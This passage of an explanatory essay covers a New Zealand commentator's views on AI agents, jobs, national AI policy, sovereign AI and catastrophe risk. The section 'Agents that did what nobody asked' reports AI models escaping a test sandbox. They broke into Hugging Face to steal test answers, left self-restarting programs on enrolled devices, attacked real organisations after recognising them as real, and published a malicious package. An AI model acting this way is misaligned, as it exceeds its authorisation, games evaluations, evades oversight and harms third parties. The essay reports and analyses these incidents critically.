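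Agents can handle much longer tasks if a lower success rate is acceptable. In METR's data, the task length at which agents succeed 50 per cent of the time is roughly four to ten times the length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6, for instance, had about an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, but reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

Whether agents were overhyped depends on what people had been promised. Even in late 2026, anyone who expected an agent to do a day's work unsupervised and trusted the result would have been disappointed. But if Reid meant that agents weren't much use, he was wrong, and his own newsletter now depends on them. Without a date for the interview, it's hard to know which agents he meant, and those of early 2025 were far weaker than those of a year later.

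AI progress may be accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous rate on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

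If AI keeps speeding up AI research, AGI could arrive sooner than the older trends suggest. Reid has given no known date or probability for AGI. He writes about "exponential AI" and lists life with AGI and superintelligence among Memia's regular subjects, so he evidently takes the prospect more seriously than the Forum did in its 2019 roadmap.

### The price of intelligence and New Zealand jobs

Reid's conversation with Hickey was about "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a piece of financial fiction written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on 22 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed it for that week's fall in the markets.

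In the story, AI agents replace large numbers of white-collar workers. These workers' spending keeps much of the economy going, and many of them have to take gig work, which pushes down wages for everyone else (Fortune, 2026). Borrowers with excellent credit records can no longer keep up their mortgage payments, so the trouble spreads to the banks. American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 per cent from its peak.

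Citrini's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, called this "a scenario, not a prediction". Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. Fortune (2026) reports that Flight used current economic data to argue that no such crisis was under way. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the crisis had begun by February 2026, but a weaker reason to rule it out in 2028.

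Citrini's scenario depends mainly on the assumption that AI keeps getting better at whatever work displaced people would turn to next. Reid's 2018 motor-car analogy, by contrast, relied on people finding new jobs as mechanics.

Reid did not endorse the whole scenario. He argued that a "radical repricing of intelligence" was happening, with intelligence priced in millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) instead of hours of human work. An employer who wants a contract summarised can pay somebody for an hour or pay an AI company for the tokens. If the tokens cost a tiny fraction as much and the summary is as good, the salary becomes hard to justify. Reid thought this "may" lead to mass white-collar job losses and economic collapse, but he also saw "plenty of avenues to be optimistic", and he gave no probability for either outcome.

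The two prices aren't quite comparable, because an employee is responsible for the result, whereas a customer pays for tokens whether or not the work is any good. If an agent gets one summary in five wrong and nobody knows which, someone has to check them all, and the employer pays for that person's hours as well as the tokens. METR also warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can replace people in eight-hour jobs. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that a computer can't mark.

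Reid's thesis is hard to reconcile with his view of agents. The less reliable agents are, the more human hours each job still needs, and the slower the repricing will be. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may have thought agents were overhyped only in the short run.

The IMF paper has the most useful recent evidence on New Zealand. Tavares estimates that about 60 per cent of the country's workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI, much the same as in Australia, Britain and the United States. The paper puts 33 per cent of workers in jobs that AI is more likely to help with, such as a judge's, and 27 per cent in jobs it is more likely to replace, such as many clerical ones. Elsewhere it puts the second group at about a third, but its breakdown by sex, 35.8 per cent of women and 21.2 per cent of men, fits 27 per cent better.

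This is a relative measure of exposure, in which "high" only means above the median. It doesn't predict how many people will lose their jobs. The changes Tavares can measure so far are modest. The share of New Zealand job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 3 per cent in 2023 to 3.4 per cent in 2025, although about 40 per cent of working-age people were using AI tools by then, according to estimates from Microsoft's data. However, the paper cites World Bank research that found a relative fall in advertisements for the occupations AI could most easily replace after ChatGPT came out. This evidence neither shows nor rules out the mass displacement Reid feared.

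The paper's growth estimates don't settle the matter either. Tavares calculates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, leaving output 6 to 15 per cent higher after a decade. The model assumes full employment, so workers whose tasks AI takes over earn less instead of losing their jobs. The Forum's 2018 model had a similar limitation.

Reid's firmest claim was that New Zealand needed to prepare for disruption "sharpish" and didn't appear to be doing so. The IMF ranks New Zealand among the ten countries best prepared for AI, but its index mostly measures how well a country can adopt the technology. New Zealand scores 0.879 for regulation and ethics but only 0.725 for human capital and labour market policies, which are closer to what worried Reid. Tavares recommends retraining, help finding new work and adequate support for people who take longer to find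 it.

The country was also short of recent data on how businesses use technology, because Statistics New Zealand paused its main survey on the subject for 2024 and 2025, just as generative AI was spreading through offices. A replacement survey planned for 2026 will ask businesses how they use AI and what effect it has had.

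## AI policy, national control and the dangers of advanced AI, 2025 to 2026

### The 2025 strategy

New Zealand published its first national AI strategy, *Investing with Confidence*, on 8 July 2025, seven years after the AI Forum called for one. According to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025), the science and technology minister, Shane Reti, wrote in the foreword that no other OECD country had taken so long.

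The strategy is about using AI, not developing it. In *Uptake focus*, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) explains that building a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT, often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that big technology companies control most of the data. MBIE's one-page summary, *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that AI could add $76 billion to GDP by 2038, but 68 per cent of small and medium-sized firms were not planning for AI. To reassure hesitant businesses, MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* promises a "light-touch and principles-based approach" that relies on existing law.

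Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand's AI strategy was "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues and all but ruled out new legislation. A commentary from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, contrasted New Zealand with the European Union, where people can contest decisions that software makes alone. Andhov (2025) argued in *New Zealand's Strategy on AI* that the country had chosen to follow instead of lead, which threatened its "technological sovereignty". Griffin wrote in *An AI nothingburger and X chief groks out* that light rules at home might even hinder technology exporters, who have to satisfy stricter regulators in Europe and, soon, Australia.

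MBIE has a good case against building a New Zealand rival to ChatGPT. Its cost argument is weaker against the options that interest Reid, which are adapting a model that somebody else has released or sharing the cost of a new one with other countries. He has no known published response to the strategy. In January 2026 he wondered in Memia whether technology might be "on the policy agenda" in an election year.

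In July Australia announced a national AI agency, and Tukaki (2026), in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*, described a new debate over whether New Zealand needed one too. In September Labour, the main opposition party, promised an Office of AI with a senior minister in charge. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the party also promised standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect lives, payment for creators whose work AI companies use, and rules to make large data centres cover their own connection costs. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) also reported plans for an online safety regulator. Academics quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, wanted a national office as well. They doubted that countries would agree to slow AI down and thought New Zealand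 should concentrate on oversight at home.

The November election did not settle these issues, and the light-touch strategy was still in place at the end of the month. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the final count left Christopher Luxon's National-led coalition without a majority, and that he needed the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks would take "as long as it takes".

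The rules inside government had become lighter still. The 2025 strategy had promised that the public sector would lead by example through responsible use of AI. But Pennington (2026) reports in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE dropped work on its internal AI policy in March 2026. Staff and their union had sent in almost 90 submissions, some about risk assessment and Māori data sovereignty. MBIE didn't tell its staff that it had dropped the work. It said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

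That same month, seven people at MBIE tried using Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. The assessment found that Copilot saved a lot of time but made things up, and that most reviewers accepted the first draft or changed very little. It still recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within two years, with people continuing to check the results. MBIE says the recommendation was not its own and has not said whether it accepts it. Pennington also reports that the government wants to cut almost 9,000 public sector jobs, largely by using more AI.

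Reid's book urged the government to automate much of its service delivery, and the trial is a small test of that idea. Human review is supposed to catch the errors, but the reviewers mostly approved the drafts with little scrutiny. If the job cuts leave fewer experienced reviewers, the reviews will probably get worse.

### Law as old software

In June 2026 Reid recorded a conversation with Tom Barraclough, a former lawyer who runs the Brainbox Institute, a technology policy think tank, and Syncopate, a company that turns regulations into structured data. The recording, Memia's *Tom Barraclough*, contains Reid's bluntest comments on government. He called old institutions "just legacy technologies" and put nation states in almost the same category. As a software architect, he expects a system that worked 10 or 15 years ago to be redundant once its environment has changed. He listed the usual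 ways to replace one, without choosing between them: rip it out, migrate in stages, or build new parts around it until the old core is no longer needed.

Reid finds lawmaking closed and "authoritarian in many ways". Parliament drafts a law in a fixed sequence of stages, as software companies used to write programs. With open-source software, by contrast, anyone can "fork" a program by copying its code and taking it in a different direction.

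The comparison is flawed because forks work when people can each run the version they like, and a landlord and a tenant can't follow different tenancy laws. Somebody has to decide which version binds them both, and whoever does so is acting as a parliament or a court. Forking would be more useful for trying out alternative drafts before a vote.

Barraclough also thinks the legal system works badly. Courts are slow, lawyers often cost more than a dispute is worth, and the only complete collection of New Zealand case law is behind a foreign publisher's paywall. He wants governments to publish law as linked data, with every version kept and every clause easy to cite. But he doesn't think of law as code, because people can argue about what the words mean and tell a court that a rule is producing a result Parliament never intended. He said that if a ministry alone turned the law into software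 and ran it, the effect would be closer to commands from a king.

The two also disagreed about whether government could change. Barraclough thought the promise of AI would persuade cautious officials to modernise their systems. He had used Claude to draft a technical standard for government software in an afternoon, a job he said would otherwise have taken nine months. Reid did not expect reform to come from the centre in New Zealand and suggested a non-profit body like the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Barraclough liked that idea, provided companies didn't run it alone.

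Reid doubts that small countries can regulate the largest AI companies. He asked how a country that "runs itself on PDFs" could regulate a trillion-dollar company with a closed ecosystem and direct access to its citizens. He said that China had managed it but that smaller countries would struggle.

He is right that New Zealand has little bargaining power, since a company could leave and lose little revenue. But Barraclough had just described how Apple built part of its latest product launch around the European Union's competition rules, so large markets do influence these companies, and a small country can copy those markets' rules. New Zealand also doesn't need any company's permission to decide how its own ministries use AI, and MBIE abandoned its policy by choice.

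Reid isn't against all regulation. In an August 2026 issue of Memia, he said the best small countries could hope for was to require technology platforms to support open-source hardware and software, along with a right to repair. He thought decades of intellectual property clauses in trade agreements would get in the way of even that.

Reid is most interested in the individual. When Barraclough suggested that communities and individuals could have sovereignty too, Reid replied that agency was "the control plane that I'm most interested in". People are becoming "almost devices attached to these models", he said, and he wondered how anyone could keep their balance against something so much more powerful. *Changing Paradigms* (Reid, 2026), a March essay for a collection aimed at New Zealand charities and businesses, is subtitled "From AI Situational Awareness to Agency". Reid's own response has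 been to install Linux on his old computers and replace paid online services with programs he wrote using AI. He aims to run far more of his technology himself by the end of 2026. Few people have the skills or time to do the same, so a national policy based on this approach would need a great deal of teaching and support.

### Sovereign AI

AI sovereignty means the control that a country, community or person has over the AI they depend on. When Barraclough first heard the phrase, he took it to mean governments building their own foundation models, and thought it "sounds terrible". He drew a diagram of everything such a project would need to get right:

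- skilled people, money and computing power
- the environmental footprint, to which Reid added the energy supply
- data, including copyright and consent
- how to select the data and train the model
- what the model may say
- who may use it, for what purpose and at what price.

Every layer has to succeed, so he called the whole thing a "one in a million perfect shot". At the data layer, for example, some people had suggested opening up the national archives for training. Barraclough expected difficult questions about Māori data, and thought many other people would also object that they hadn't handed over their records for that purpose. He also imagined the row over the model's answer the first time somebody asked it whether the country is called Aotearoa or New Zealand. Even China, with all its money and central control, has to negotiate these things with its own companies.

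He admits this is "a little bit of a straw man", because many supporters of sovereign AI never wanted a single government model. His more useful test is to remove one layer at a time and ask whether the result is still sovereign. He would not call a publicly funded New Zealand model sovereign if it was trained on local data and kept in the country but nobody knew how to use it well. He also would not call a perfect model sovereign if no local data centre could run it. His slides for the Brainbox Institute therefore put AI literacy and data first, "then maybe new models", preferably several.

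Barraclough cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in Northland, as an example of sovereignty that works. It has built language models that the community owns, and the community decides how people may use them. The journalist Karen Hao ends *Empire of AI*, a book critical of OpenAI, with Te Hiku as the hopeful alternative. Reid admired what it had done on "pretty much a shoestring budget". Te Hiku succeeded partly because it avoided most of Barraclough's layers, since one community with shared values was making tools for its own purposes. New Zealanders who want a general-purpose assistant still have to get one elsewhere.

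Reid looks to open models for that. He compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to Windows and macOS, and open models to Linux. Most open models come from Chinese companies and are only "open-weight", which means anyone can download and run the trained model, but the developer doesn't release everything that went into making it. In Memia in July, he urged countries outside the US and China to "invest deeply in the 'third way' of fully open-source AI ecosystems". He told Barraclough that teams in small countries would have to work together to counterbalance the American and Chinese labs.

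Events in June gave him a strong argument for downloadable models, which a government can't switch off once a New Zealand company has them. On 12 June the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The models were offline for 19 days. Priyandita concluded in *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that dependence on foreign AI "carries strategic risk". When Washington lifted the controls, ASPI's *US export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* warned that access now depended more on American security judgements.

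China may not keep sharing its best models, though. A late July issue of Memia (2026) reports that Beijing was consulting its AI companies about restricting foreign access to them, and Reid expects it to do so once Chinese models overtake American ones. Open models can also be expensive to run. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time, needed at least US$150,000 worth of hardware. These problems strengthen the case for the third way, since countries that only use other countries' open models have no control over the supply. But Reid has not said how much it would cost. Several small countries could share the cost, but they would also have to agree on what the model may produce, which Barraclough thinks is already hard for a single country.

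They also disagreed about privacy. Barraclough was excited by "confidential computing", in which the hardware proves that a cloud company can't see its customers' data. Someone could then use a powerful model on a remote server without trusting the server's owner. Reid was more sceptical of Apple's version because, as he understood it, the system isn't open source, so users have to rely on Apple's promise inside a "walled garden".

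### Mythos and the four-month gap

Anthropic at first kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Reid told Barraclough that this was "a fantastic piece of pre-IPO marketing" and that the claim of danger was "absolutely ludicrous". He also said that the company had since released it, which was not quite accurate. According to Dragoman's *Washington pulls its most powerful AI offline* (2026), Mythos 5 went to selected governments and companies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software, while the public got Fable 5, a version with safety limits.

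Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had an obvious interest in making its product sound powerful, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false. Dragoman reports that the director of America's National Security Agency told a senator that Mythos had broken into almost every classified US system within hours. This is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but the director, unlike Anthropic, was not selling shares. Reid also took Mythos seriously. Straight after the marketing remark, he quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that such a model might find bugs in the law as easily as in software, then argued that whoever controls the most powerful models will be able to exploit the legal system.

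Reid mainly argued that any danger would be short-lived. A model like Mythos might uncover a thousand new "zero-days" (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in a day, which would help attackers for a while. But open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so everybody would soon have the same ability and attackers would lose their advantage. He wondered, though, whether the leading labs might widen the gap.

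The last step of Reid's argument is weak because when an open model catches up, attackers can download it too, without the safety limits a company might impose on its own service. Defenders gain an advantage only if they have already found and fixed the flaws, and giving them the model first provides time to do that. So if Reid is right about the four months, they are a good reason for the cautious release he ridiculed.

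The gap may also be longer than he thinks. A June issue of Memia (2026) cites an estimate of four months from Epoch AI, a research group, up from three the previous October. Another analysis in the same issue, based on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on the public ones. Memia also reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on exploiting software flaws in a British and American evaluation in July, against 76 per cent for the top American models.

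In August Reid wrote in Memia that "bugs get found and bugs get fixed", and that people could use the best models for defence as well as attack. An incident that summer partly supports him. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tried to analyse a break-in, safety limits on American models blocked its requests, so its team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This shows that open models can help defenders, but because the break-in had already happened, it is little evidence of whether defenders will find the next flaw before attackers do.

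### Agents that did what nobody asked

In Memia in January, Reid summed up his view that most technologies are neutral as "Judge the user, not the tech." About six months later, two AI companies disclosed break-ins that no user had wanted.

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a sealed-off computing environment. The models escaped through an unknown flaw and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face probably had the test answers and broke in to steal them. Memia reports that they took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the breach and contacted the FBI.

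Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during similar tests. A testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A newer research model stopped without intervention. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs and blamed the test set-up, not the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people want).

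One can still judge the users, since OpenAI's staff ran a dangerous test with weak containment, and Anthropic and its partner left a security gap. The late July issue of Memia features a proposal by Yair Halberstadt to make companies liable for what their models do, as if the companies had done it themselves. That would extend Reid's rule to agents, because somebody always deploys them.

But liability only determines who pays. To prevent another break-in, a company also has to know how its model behaves, and the rule is misleading about that. Opus 4.7 and the research model came from the same company and faced the same kind of test, but only one stopped. The difference lay in the technology, which, unlike a hammer, can have values and go looking for an answer sheet. Reid partly concedes this in his editorial policy, which says that American and Chinese models have their countries' values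 built in.

Reid called the disclosures "primarily a PR exercise" to capture headlines before the companies sold shares, though he accepted that the threat from hacking had grown. But they were an odd way to seek publicity, given the scrutiny that Memia itself reports. The European Commission opened talks with both companies just as it gained the power to fine them, and safety groups demanded a federal investigation in the United States.

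### Superintelligence and catastrophe

Reid has long been interested in the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day improve so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. In the AI Corner interview, he discussed Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea, and whether the singularity is frightening or exciting. He also lists transhumanism, the use of technology to move beyond human limits, among Memia's regular subjects.

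By August 2026 Reid was describing himself in Memia as "unconvinced by the AGI-pilled investment thesis". He preferred to think of AI in terms of Darwinian evolution, in which raw intelligence is only one of many traits that help something survive. He suggested it "could equally be argued" that more intelligence would soon bring only small competitive gains, and that energy efficiency, decentralised computing or acceptance by society might then matter more.

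This is a fair challenge to investors who assume that the smartest model wins everything. It is less reassuring about safety, because a more intelligent system could presumably improve at several of the other things on his list, such as using less energy. Evolution also favours whatever survives and spreads, whether or not it is good for people.

Reid responded curtly to warnings of catastrophe. When a *New York Times* article argued that AI could act beyond human restraint, he replied, "Switch the data centre power off." That works if somebody notices in time and knows which data centre to switch off. OpenAI took days to notice what its agent was doing. By then the agent had enrolled 181 devices in Hugging Face's private network and was running programs there that restarted themselves. Turning off OpenAI's servers would probably have stopped the model, but might not have stopped everything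 it had left running. Reid's answer also fits badly with his enthusiasm for open models, because switching off one data centre can't stop a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Over 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter that summer asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the means to coordinate a slowdown, not an immediate one. Reid was "so cynical about this as well". He doubted that Chinese labs would join, and thought the letter could look like "protectionist theatre" even though most signatories were sincere. The doubt about China is reasonable, but it is also the problem the signatories wanted to solve, since nobody will slow down alone or trust a promise they can't check.

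Reid is not known to have given a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or a date for superintelligence. He worries far more about a few companies and governments controlling AI than about people losing control of it altogether.
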